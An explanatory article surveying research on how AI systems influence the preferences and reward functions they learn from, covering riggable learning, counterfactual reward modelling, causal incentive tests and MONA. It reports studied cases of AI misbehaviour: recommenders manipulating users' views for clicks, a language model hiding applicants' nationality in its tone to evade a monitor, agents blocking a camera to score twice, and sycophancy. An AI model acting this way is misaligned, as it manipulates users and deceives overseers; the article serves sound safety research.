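In the post's example, an agent can either wait for a human to confirm its reward function or pick one at random. Either action is equally likely to produce each of two results. A process that learns only from the human is uninfluenceable, but one that also accepts the random result is influenceable. The second process would be uninfluenceable if a hidden starting state made the random result always match the human's answer, and a single agent could not rule this out by observation. But that would be a different environment, because two agents sharing the original one could get different results if one waited and the other picked at random.

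The post also describes uninfluenceability as being unriggable given all background information about the universe. This recalls Armstrong's 2015 requirement, which also covers facts the agent has not discovered. Applying that requirement to the estimate rules out many useful questions, because asking a question whose answer is already settled can move the estimate in a predictable direction. The target, however, satisfies the requirement automatically.

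### The envelope

Many learning processes do not come with a target. A child who follows the advice of the first parent they ask has a procedure for choosing a career but no view about which career is correct. Armstrong and colleagues show how to derive a target from any such procedure and illustrate the method with three instructions to a new agent.

The first instruction tells the agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. This is uninfluenceable because the agent can only find out what the envelope contains. The second refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, so the agent can write its own reward function and put it inside. The third refers to what somebody would have written in an hour's time if the agent had been off. The agent can still tamper with the envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because its own message is no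 evidence of what a person would have written with the agent off.

The general construction replaces "off" with any default policy π₀. For each world u, it defines the target as

P(R | η_π₀, u) = Σ P(h_n | π₀, u) × P(R | h_n, ρ)

where the sum runs over complete histories. In words, we suppose that the agent had followed the default policy in world u and ask which reward function the original process ρ would have produced. The real agent may follow another policy, and it treats everything it sees as evidence about that hypothetical result.

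If the default policy is to ask the mother, the target is Banker in BB and BD, and Doctor in DB and DD. The father's answer matters only as evidence of what the mother would have said. It reveals the target if the parents always agree, and gives no information about it if their answers are unrelated. The comparison agent in the gridworld worked this way. Its default policy was to move east three times, which took it to the mother.

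How the designer models chance also matters. Suppose the mother tosses a coin to choose her answer when asked, and the designer models this as a single random environment. The formula averages over both results, so the target is an even mixture of Banker and Doctor. An agent that asks and hears "banker" will keep the even mixture, because it has learned nothing about the environment. If the designer instead uses environments that each fix how the coin will land, the agent learns the target by asking.

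The designer has to supply the original learning process, the default policy, and a model of possible worlds detailed enough to predict what would have happened under that policy. Armstrong (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describes two standard defaults. An inactive agent does nothing, while a pure learning agent follows a script for finding out what people want. Inactivity works in the envelope example because somebody will write in the envelope anyway. It would be useless in the child example, because a child who asks nobody has an even mixture in every world, and that mixture would become the target in all of them. A default policy must therefore allow the relevant information to appear, and its influence must be one that people would accept.

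Armstrong notes that the method is also not useful if people want to direct the agent in the actual world, because it obeys the choice they would have made in a hypothetical one. The paper's alternative is a button that a human can press to change the agent's reward function. Very rarely, a quantum event presses the button automatically or blocks it, and only these rare cases count towards the agent's reward. When the agent sees that the button is down, it can rule out a block but not an automatic press, so it behaves as the human wanted. It has no motive to influence the human, because the human cannot affect the quantum events. But if the two events are equally likely and the human is about to press the button, the agent devotes half of its effort to preparing for a block.

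### Two designs for reward modelling

Everitt and colleagues developed similar ideas in their work on reward tampering. They describe two designs, uninfluenceable reward modelling and counterfactual reward modelling, and Armstrong and colleagues confirm that both are uninfluenceable in the strict sense.

In uninfluenceable reward modelling, which the 2021 version of the paper calls direct learning, the target is the reward function the user actually has in mind, which the agent never observes. The agent treats what the user says and does as evidence about it. Armstrong points out that, for the agent, the user's reward function is part of the unknown environment, so this design has the structure of a rule that assigns reward functions to worlds.

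The designer must specify how probable each piece of evidence would be under each possible reward function. The agent can't learn this from experience, because it can never compare the evidence with the true reward function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the danger of getting these probabilities wrong in a version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid that contains an expert and a fool. The fool always recommends collecting both rocks and diamonds, whatever the user wants. An agent that knows this ignores the fool, but one whose designer gave both advisers equal credibility may consult both and average their answers. It then arrives at the wrong reward function even though it updates its beliefs correctly.

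Counterfactual reward modelling uses the construction from the envelope example. The designer chooses a policy known to be safe, perhaps by training an agent in a closed simulation only until it is reasonably competent. The real agent then predicts what feedback this policy would have received, and a simple reward model treats the predicted feedback as accurate. In the grid, the safe policy stays in the left half, where it can meet only the expert. Even if the real agent has explored the whole map and met the fool, it optimises the reward function that the expert's feedback would have produced.

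This design makes it less important to specify how far to trust every possible source. But the agent needs an accurate causal model, and people must give feedback the same way in the actual world as they would have under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues expect both designs to require a lot of computation.

Neither design removes every reason to interfere with people. The agent still gains from better evidence about the target. Designers usually want it to seek such evidence, but Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcibly interrogate the user to get it. The interrogation could leave the target unchanged in every possible world and so satisfy the ban on individual effects.

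### What designers must settle in advance

Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable". This is a serious drawback, because one of the main reasons to involve people is to let them make corrections.

The designer of an uninfluenceable process must therefore specify it carefully in advance. If the target is what a parent would say, the designer has to define "parent" and "asking" well enough for a machine to recognise both. Armstrong and colleagues note that this may require solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols inside a system come to refer to things outside it. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

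Everitt and colleagues propose a partial remedy for mistakes in the specification. The agent can be uninfluenceable with respect to the reward function but indifferent to changes in the learning process. It would plan with its current rule for interpreting evidence and have no reason to resist if the designers replaced that rule. People could then correct a badly chosen rule, but the agent's behaviour could affect which rule is in force at any given time.

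A deeper difficulty is that the target may not exist yet. In the discussion under *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one commenter argued that people have no coherent values about the long-term future until they have reflected on them, so such values cannot be a fact about the starting state that explains how people behave now. Another replied that these values already exist implicitly in the algorithm a person's brain runs. If so, they could serve as the target, though they would be hard to read.

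The counterfactual construction can avoid this dispute by defining the target as whatever values people would have formed under the default policy. The post's author gave a similar reply, but added that some results would be more stable than others. Narrow preferences, such as those about having a pleasant time now, are the same under many different defaults, whereas values about the long-term future depend heavily on the details of the default.

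## The case for comparing whole distributions

People often form their values while interacting with an AI system, so a designer may be unable to say which reward function is correct in each possible world. A middle position avoids this problem by counting a policy as influential if it changes the probabilities of the reward functions that an agent learns or a person comes to hold. This test doesn't depend on what would have happened to the same person, in the same world, under another policy.

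### Comparison with inaction

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model people whose preferences change over time, partly because of the AI system they use. They write θ_t for a person's cognitive state at time t, which covers whatever affects the person's evaluation of the system, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. Over H steps, a person passes through a sequence θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1}, and the distribution of such sequences under inaction is the "natural reward evolution". According to their Definition 6, a policy π influences the reward if

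P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop)

where π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing.

Any difference between the distributions counts, even if the system gains nothing from it. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. They say this objective creates an incentive for influence if random actions happen to change people's preferences, because every optimal policy then changes the distribution.

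They call a reward function "uninfluenceable" if every available policy leads to the natural evolution. This condition is weaker than Armstrong and colleagues' condition of the same name. For example, the child with four equally likely worlds meets the weaker condition if the only choice is which parent to ask, but fails the stricter one.

Inaction can be hard to define for a system such as a recommender, which has to show its users something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues let a recommender choose between news and clickbait. They treat news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would probably show it by default, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, showing news would count as influence.

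Designers could also use the definition as a constraint, letting the system maximise people's reward only through policies that preserve the natural evolution. Carroll and colleagues tried this on their examples and found that inaction was the only optimal policy in most of them. The constraint also rules out welcome changes, including those people seek from a tutor or a therapy chatbot.

The test also does not suit the agent's own beliefs. Asking a parent instead of nobody changes the distribution of the child's estimates, so applying the test to beliefs would forbid useful questions, just as a ban on individual effects would. The test makes more sense for things the system should leave alone, such as the correct reward function or a user's political views.

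### From distance to divergence

Ryan Carey, who had suggested the link between Armstrong's terms and treatment effects, later defined a measure of influence that works within a single world. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, considers a variable W, such as a user's opinions, and a baseline policy π′. A distance function δ measures how far apart two values of W are. There is an impact incentive on W if every optimal policy π satisfies

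E[δ(W_π(u), W_π′(u))] > c

for some possible world u, where c is a positive threshold. Once we fix the world and both policies, there is normally nothing left to average, so the expectation is just the distance. A single world in which the outcomes are far enough apart is sufficient.

Carey introduced the impact incentive to cover side effects. For example, a recommender may show persuasive videos only because users already like to click on them, but still change the users' opinions. A causal graph is sometimes enough to rule out an impact incentive. If no path leads from the agent's decision to W, the decision cannot affect W. If no path leads from the decision to the reward, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so the agent has no reason to depart from it.

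To calculate the distance, however, we need to know what opinions the same user would have had under the baseline. Carey therefore suggests comparing the distribution of W under π with its distribution under π′, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. An experimenter can estimate both distributions by randomly assigning users to the two policies. In a footnote on a related proposal, Carey notes that the definition would need reworking to use this divergence, because it is a function of distributions rather than particular outcomes.

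For two distributions P and Q, the divergence in bits is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over all outcomes x that have positive probability under P. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Here P is the distribution under the agent's policy and Q the distribution under the baseline.

### Users pushed to either extreme

Suppose a news assistant's users each end up with one of three political outlooks, and each outlook has a reward function that scores articles.

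| Outlook | Score for a left-wing article | Score for a right-wing article | Probability under inaction | Probability with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Moderate | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Far right | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Under inaction, the average score for a left-wing article is 0.1 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 5. With the assistant, it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 5. The average score for a right-wing article is also 5 in both cases, so there is no average effect, even though the share of users with extreme views has risen from 20% to 80%. The divergence is

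0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.1) = 0.8 − 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 bits.

This number measures how quickly we could detect the assistant's influence from the results. Each user's outlook provides on average 1.2 bits of evidence that the assistant had an influence, so five users provide 6 bits, or odds of 64 to 1.

The average stays the same despite the change only because the moderates' scores lie exactly halfway between those of the extremes. Suppose there is also a balanced article, which moderates score at 8 and everyone else at 2. Its average score falls from 6.8 under inaction to 3.2 with the assistant, so comparing average reward functions would also reveal the influence.

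The divergence has drawbacks as a measure of how large an influence is. It depends only on probabilities, so moving a user to a slightly different outlook can count as much as moving them to an extreme one, whereas Carey's distance function can assign these changes different distances. The divergence is also small when the influence is severe but rare. If a system raised the share of people with some harmful belief from 1% to 3%, the divergence would be about 0.02 bits, which a designer who tolerated small divergences might ignore. The divergence is infinite if even one outcome is possible with the system but impossible under the baseline.

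Whole sequences of views are much harder to compare than final views. With three outlooks and ten weekly measurements, there are 59,049 possible sequences, so even a large experiment would never observe most of them, and chance differences between the two groups would look like influence. Keeping the agent's behaviour close to a trusted baseline can limit how far the distributions of views diverge, without measuring anyone's views. If users respond to the same behaviour in the same way under both policies, the distributions of their views cannot diverge more than the distributions of the interactions that produced them.

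### Two groups that swap views

Suppose 1,000 people use another assistant. Half are on the left and half on the right, and none would switch sides if the assistant did nothing. The assistant converts every one of them to the other side. Each side still has 500 people, so the divergence between the distributions of final views with and without the assistant's action is zero, even though the assistant has changed everybody's mind.

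Under Carey's formal definition, the swap has an impact. If the distance is 1 whenever two views differ, it is 1 for every user. But Carey also explains the idea less formally, as whether demanding optimal behaviour changes the distribution of W. By that standard, the swap has no impact on the final views.

Definition 6 of Carroll and colleagues detects this swap because each sequence includes the person's starting view. Under inaction, everyone's sequence is left–left or right–right, while with the assistant it is left–right or right–left. But the definition fails if the users start out alike. Suppose all 1,000 are undecided, 500 would move left and 500 right under inaction, and the assistant reverses each person's result. Half of the sequences are then undecided–left and half undecided–right under both policies, so by Definition 6 the assistant has no influence, even though everyone ends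 up on the opposite side from where they would have been.

Better records can reveal some of these effects. Suppose half of the users are young and half are old, and under inaction 80% of the young would move left and 80% of the old would move right. With the assistant, 80% of the young move right and 80% of the old move left. The divergence among the young is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 1.2 bits, and it is the same among the old. A comparison within groups can miss only effects that cancel out among people with identical records.

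### Whether decisions need counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid has long argued that causal inference should do without comparisons between what happened and what would have happened. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000), he objects that nobody can observe what would have happened or check the assumptions made about it, although the conclusions may depend on those assumptions. He considers counterfactual arguments unnecessary and potentially misleading for predicting the effects of an action.

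In the lecture *Causal Inference Isn't What You Think It Is*, Dawid (2020) imagines someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take aspirin. Let P₁ be the distribution of the headache's duration if they take it, P₀ the distribution if they don't, and L(y) the loss from a headache of duration y. They should take the aspirin if the expected loss under P₁ is no greater than under P₀. An experiment can supply both distributions, and the decision requires nothing else. They don't need to know how long a treated person's headache would have lasted without treatment.

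Dawid applies the same reasoning to the meaning of "no effect". The statistician Jerzy Neyman took it to mean that the average effect over the units in an experiment is zero. Ronald Fisher described it as the treatments making no difference to the results, which could mean no effect on any unit. Dawid replies that any test we can perform tests something weaker than that, for instance that the results in both groups come from the same distribution. He considers this a perfectly good meaning of "no effect".

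The argument is strong for a designer choosing between two assistants. The distributions are enough to reject the assistant that drives moderates to the extremes. If only the final views matter, the distributions also give the designer no reason to prefer an assistant that leaves everyone alone to one that swaps the two sides, since both result in 500 people on each side.

But this conclusion assumes a loss function that depends only on users' final views. Suppose the designer instead counts a loss of 1 for every user whose final view differs from the one they would otherwise have held. The first assistant then has a loss of 0 and the second a loss of 1,000, although their distributions of final views are the same. Dawid's rule cannot handle such a loss, because the loss depends on two outcomes for the same person. The disagreement is therefore partly moral. Someone who thinks it wrongs a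 person to convert them against their own leanings, even if another conversion balances it in the totals, has a reason to care about more than the distributions.

Harm and manipulation are done to particular people. A user who has become an extremist may ask whether the assistant was responsible, and the shares of extremists under the two policies do not settle that. Judea Pearl's *Comment*, a response published with Dawid's 2000 article, makes this point using Dawid's own distinction between asking whether aspirin will help a headache and asking whether a headache went away because of the aspirin. The second question concerns the probability that the headache would have persisted without aspirin, given that the person took it and recovered. Pearl challenged Dawid to express this probability without counterfactuals, and compared refusing to use them to banning division so that nobody divides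 by zero.

Dawid largely accepts the point about responsibility. In the interview *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he says that questions about the causes of a known outcome still seem to require some counterfactual construction, which he dislikes but cannot replace. He does not make the same concession for decisions about what to do next. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), a reply to proposals by Pearl and others for choosing medical treatments, calls their approach "dangerously misguided".

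Dawid also doubts that there is always a fact about what would have happened. In his framework, chance can affect a response even after treatment. If an undecided user's views depend on chance events during the conversations, there may be no answer to how that user would have turned out without the conversations. Similarly, if a parent would toss a coin to answer a request but nobody asks, there is no answer to what the parent would have said. Pearl replies that a possible world can include every condition that affects the person, before and after the treatment, so the outcome looks random only because we don't know them all.

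Pearl adds that repeated trials can test claims about individuals. If aspirin cured someone's last headache, it should be more likely than average to help with the next one, provided the person has not changed. That condition is reasonable for headaches but hard to meet for values, because an assistant that has changed a user's political views has also changed the person on whom an experimenter would repeat the trial.

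## The case for removing the incentive instead of the effect

A news recommender may change its users' political views without gaining anything from the change, while another may change them because the new views make its users easier to please. On one view, influence is manipulative when the agent uses it as a means to an end, which only the second recommender does. A test for manipulation should then check whether the agent gains reward by its influence, not how much influence it has.

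### When an agent gains by its influence

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Its designers want it to adapt to each user's interests without using polarising posts to make clicks more predictable. In the paper's causal graph, posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by influencing the user's later opinions.

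Suppose political posts turn moderate users into partisans, while apolitical posts leave them moderate. The table gives the share of posts that users click on.

| Posts shown | Clicks from moderate users | Clicks from partisan users |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 50% | 80% |
| Apolitical | 60% | 40% |

Users who see political posts become partisans, so they click on these posts 80% of the time, compared with 60% for apolitical posts. The recommender therefore gets the most clicks by showing political posts. To find out how much it gains by changing opinions, we keep the political posts but give users the opinions they would have had after seeing apolitical ones. The click rate then falls from 80% to 50%.

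The formal definition makes the same comparison. Let D be the agent's decision, X the variable it might influence, and U its total reward. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy π, there is some alternative decision d for which

E_π[U_{X_d} | c] ≠ E_π[U | c]

where c is what the agent knows when it decides. U_{X_d} is the reward if X took the value it would have had under d, while the agent's actual decision had all its other effects. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, note that this amounts to a nonzero average effect of the decision on reward by way of X.

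The incentive test therefore also uses an average, but it averages the reward gained through the influence. In the example of the child and the two parents, let X be the career the child learns to value. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, replacing the mother's answer with the father's leaves the expected score at 5.5. The child therefore has no incentive, even though the choice of parent determines X in half of the worlds. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the same replacement lowers the score from 10 to 1, so the child has an incentive. In both cases, the test agrees with unriggability.

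Designers rarely know such numbers, but they may know which variables affect which. Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive over X is possible only if the graph contains a directed path from the decision through X to the reward. Without such a path, either the decision cannot affect X or X cannot affect the reward, so U_{X_d} equals U in every possible world. If there is one, some set of numbers would produce an incentive, but the graph does not determine whether the actual numbers do or how strong the incentive is.

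The path must also start at the decision, because an agent may benefit from a change it cannot make. Carey and colleagues point out that an earlier definition ignored this, and so implied that every chess program has an incentive to control whether its opponent immediately resigns.

In the recommender's graph, a path runs from posts through later opinions to clicks. The designers can't stop posts from affecting later opinions, but they can stop those opinions from affecting the reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted from a separate model of the user's original opinions. To keep the effects of earlier posts out of the predictions, they propose training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own.

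### Scoring actions as if the influence had not happened

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this repair into a general method for protecting what they call "delicate" parts of the world. These are parts for which a reward is hard to specify and which deliberate action can easily harm. Political beliefs are an example, since designers may not know which beliefs people should hold and may have no right to decide. Another is the computer memory that stores the reward function. Designers could penalise the agent for altering it, but the altered function might no longer contain the penalty.

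The method has four steps:

1. The designer chooses a protected variable Z and a default action.
2. A causal model predicts how Z would develop after the default action.
3. For each available action, the agent calculates the reward it would get if Z developed in that way and everything else followed from the action.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest calculated reward, observes what has really happened to Z, and repeats the calculation for its next action.

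If showing apolitical posts is the default, the calculation treats all users as moderates, so political posts score 50% and apolitical posts score 60%. The recommender therefore shows apolitical posts, and its users stay moderate.

But this outcome depends on the click rates. Suppose moderates click on 70% of political posts instead of 50%. An ordinary recommender still has an incentive to change opinions, because partisans click on 80%. The path-specific objective removes that incentive, but political posts still score 70% and apolitical ones 60%, so the recommender shows political posts and its users become partisans, just as they would with the ordinary recommender.

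One definition of intent that Carey considers separates these two cases. It counts an influence as intended only if, without it, the chosen policy would do no better than the alternative. This is true when moderates click on 50% of political posts, but not when they click on 70%. Intent also depends on the agent's beliefs about the world, whereas an instrumental control incentive depends on how the world actually works.

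Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to predict the protected variable, Z. The designer can simulate what would happen under a trusted policy, write a rule for how Z usually changes, or hold Z at its current value. They consider simulation the most principled choice, but it requires a good model of the whole system. The prediction must not depend on the agent's action, because the action could then affect the reward through Z again. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure the resulting objective without further assumptions.

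Counterfactual reward modelling is a special case of this method in which the reward function is the protected variable. In that case, the agent's actions cannot change the target. When the protected variable is a user's opinions, the agent can change them but calculates as if it couldn't.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent can take the long way or the short way, but a person is standing on the short path. It can also barge into the person, who then falls into a river, though barging itself earns no points.

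| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point | 1 point |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short way and earns 10 points. A path-specific objective can make the person's position the protected variable, which the calculation holds at its current value. With the person on the path, the short way is worth nothing, and barging doesn't help because the calculation keeps the person there. The agent therefore takes the long way for 1 point. A designer who foresaw the problem could instead deduct 11 points for barging, which would reduce the ordinary agent's total to −1. The path-specific objective leads to the same good behaviour without anyone having to choose a penalty.

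Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. When it observes this, it takes the short way, because the calculation now assumes the person is in the river. Its average reward rises to 1.43 points, or falls to 0.9 once the penalty for barging is included. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since the agent adapts to events it did not seek. But the objective gives the agent no reason to be careful near the river.

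### Slower drift in a simulated recommender

A larger experiment used a simulation that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had developed, with 10 types of users, 10 types of articles and 20 separate environments. Small neural networks recommended articles and earned a point for each click. When a user clicked, users of that type became more likely to return. Users also grew more interested in whatever type of article they saw.

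Every 10 steps, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst, which favoured recommenders that had made their own users more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues therefore changed the score used for selection. They protected users' preferences but not users' loyalty, because they assumed that a recommender may legitimately win loyalty through good service. In one version, they held preferences at their starting values. In another, they simulated how preferences would develop under random recommendations. In a third, they assumed that each user came to like their favourite type of article slightly more at every step.

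Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. The slower drift suggests that selection for predictable users had caused part of the original change.

Preferences still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender repeatedly shows users the same topics, which strengthens their interest whether or not the recommender benefits. Moving recommenders to different users at every step, as Krueger and colleagues had proposed, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommenders more accurate. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much of the remaining drift was harmful,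 since they did not know what a desirable change in preferences would look like.

### What the method permits

A path-specific objective therefore permits both individual and average effects on the protected variable, so it makes an agent safe only if influence that the agent does not seek is harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable "stable" if it meets this condition, and compare it to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right places but withstands random, even rough, handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. Good outcomes cannot prove that a variable is stable, since a single bad one could still refute the claim.

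Designers who cannot rely on stability could penalise the agent for any change in users' opinions. Carey points out that this creates a new instrumental control incentive, because the agent gains by keeping opinions close to the baseline. The agent might, for example, discourage users from discovering new interests. Carey still prefers a penalty in some situations, such as when political campaigners use a platform to radicalise people and the designers want the recommender to counteract the campaigners.

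### Matching players in a game

Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a harder problem in 2021. In their example, a mobile game's AI system chooses a new player's opponent and earns reward when the player buys weapons. A player who loses to a stronger opponent with an expensive weapon may credit the weapon for the defeat and buy one. To stop the system from exploiting this, the designers protect the player's ranking of the weapons by making the system predict purchases as if the match had left that ranking unchanged.

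This works if the choice is between an opponent with a plain longsword and one with a flashy but equally good sword. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, and only the ranking of the two swords differs. When the original ranking is restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so it gains nothing by choosing the opponent with the flashy sword.

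If the flashy sword is replaced with a flashy mace, a player who faces the mace learns something about fighting with maces and also comes to overrate them. The assumed prices in the table are $2 for a longsword and $10 for a mace.

| Opponent's weapon | Player learns to use | Player's ranking after the match | Actual purchase | Prediction with original ranking, if ranking drives purchases | Prediction with original ranking, if skill drives purchases |
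|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Swords | Unchanged | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Mace | Maces | Favours the mace | $10 | $2 | $10 |

The system needs to predict what a player would buy after learning to use a mace but keeping the original ranking. Its data include no such player, because skill and ranking always change together, so the data fit both explanations in the last two columns equally well. If the system uses the explanation based on skill, it will choose the opponent with the mace, exactly as it would have without the protection.

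More data may not help much. Among many players, a few might learn about maces without changing their ranking, but they are likely to be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on this one customer.

In the 2020 paper that Armstrong and Gorman criticised, Carey and colleagues had already warned that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another. Everitt answered the objection by saying that the concept describes an agent's goals. Influencing a variable can be a subgoal only if the variable lies on a path to the reward, but an agent may still influence other variables as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues had changed the name from "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong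 replied that the danger goes beyond side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the ranking.

Everitt is right about the definition, but Armstrong's point matters more to the player, who ends up with an overpriced mace either way. The fix depends on why players really buy maces. If they buy them because of the ranking, the system has the wrong causal model, and the designers could correct it by teaching some players to use maces without a showy defeat. If they buy them because of skill, the model is right and the system earns its reward through a variable that nobody protected. The designers could protect skill too, but each protected variable leaves the system fewer ways to earn its reward. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system may systematically influence a variable that shares information with the reward, even without an incentive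 to do so. Their example is a user for whom the most interesting content is also the most radicalising.

### One machine, two diagrams

Whether an incentive exists can also depend on how we model the agent. Carey shows this with an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which a system uses Q-learning in a two-step task. The system's action affects the next state of its surroundings, and that state affects the reward. If we treat the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, this path from action to reward may give it an incentive to control the state.

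A Q-learner chooses by comparing its estimates of how much reward each action will bring if taken in the current state. We could treat only the part that makes this comparison as the agent, with the estimate as its reward. The estimate depends on the current state and the action, and no path to it runs through the next state. The incentive to influence the next state therefore disappears from the diagram, although the machine and its behaviour are the same. Training has already built the benefits of that influence into the estimates, so the influence may still serve the original objective precisely.

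A designer could therefore declare a system free of an incentive just by redrawing its diagram. A path-specific objective, by contrast, changes the rewards from which the system learns. Still, a claim that a system has no incentive means little unless it specifies what counts as the agent and its reward. Carey hopes that more basic principles could determine which variables are decisions, but expects that even those principles would depend partly on modelling choices.

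Whether an agent has an incentive also depends on its other decisions. In another of Carey's examples, an agent earns a point for opening a lock with the combination 9-9. It has an incentive to control the second digit only if it entered a 9 first, because after an 8 the lock will stay shut whatever it does next.

### Tests on language models

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the incentive criterion to harmful multi-step plans. Their method trains an agent to choose each action for its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, ignoring rewards from later steps. They prove that the agent then has no instrumental control incentive over later states or rewards, and they describe the recommender that earns predicted clicks as a special case.

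In one test, a language model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always indicated the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed it. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced this model's performance but made almost no difference to a model trained with MONA.

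The hidden signals returned when approval depended on results. In this version, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the copy's success determined how much approval the summary received. The model learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of the summary. A path-specific objective has the same weakness if the predicted course of the protected variable depends on the agent's action.

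MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for instance by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. It therefore cannot prevent sycophancy, in which a single flattering reply earns a good rating. This is a large gap for an agent that learns its reward function from people, because the people who give the approval are the ones it might manipulate.

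*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined another of the original tests, in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box falling in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. In the original researchers' published data, agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time, and agents trained with MONA never did. Those MONA agents had a perfect source of approval, which Heath replaced with classifiers that had to learn what to approve. The best of the resulting agents also never cheated, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. They had little chance to learn to block the camera because they had barely learned to push a box into the hole.

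## The case that no measure of effect identifies manipulation

Critics of causal tests argue that neither the size of an effect nor the benefit to whoever causes it separates manipulation from legitimate influence. A good teacher may greatly change what a student cares about, do it on purpose and earn a living from it, yet few people would call this manipulation. A con artist may need to influence a victim only slightly.

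*The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of forum posts, argues that human values are malleable, that only some changes in them are legitimate, and that AI systems are increasingly able to steer such changes. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper with the same argument, concludes that a system can fail people by changing their values illegitimately or by preventing a legitimate change. A ban on all effects rules out illegitimate changes, but it also forbids the system from helping anyone change for the better.

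*Constructive Alignment* gathers psychological evidence that people partly form their preferences as they make choices and answer questions. After making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less. They favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the probabilities are identical. Even asking people what they want can therefore change what they want, and the paper calls influence on preferences "neither bad nor avoidable". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that people are more likely to trust an assistant that follows their values closely, which makes the assistant more likely to shape those values.

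### When the reward function is part of the state

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a "dynamic reward Markov decision process". In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and one fixed reward function scores every step. In the dynamic version, the person's cognitive state θ changes too. The model specifies

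T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability that the surroundings move from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the system takes action a. The reward function of each cognitive state can score any step, including steps the person goes through in a different cognitive state. In the same way, a sober person can have a view about what a bartender should serve them once they are drunk.

One step can therefore have several scores, and the model includes no rule for which one counts. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have.

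In the main example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist. If it does nothing, he returns to his original views.

| Who scores the step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his original views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob scores each step by the views he holds when it begins. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over time pursue roughly this "real-time reward", because a click expresses what the user wants at that moment. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H points. Showing conspiracy theories throughout loses 100 points at the first step and, once Bob is converted, earns 100 at every later step, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200. Doing nothing therefore scores higher over two steps (20 points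 to 0), but showing conspiracy theories scores higher over three (100 to 30), and its lead grows with every further step.

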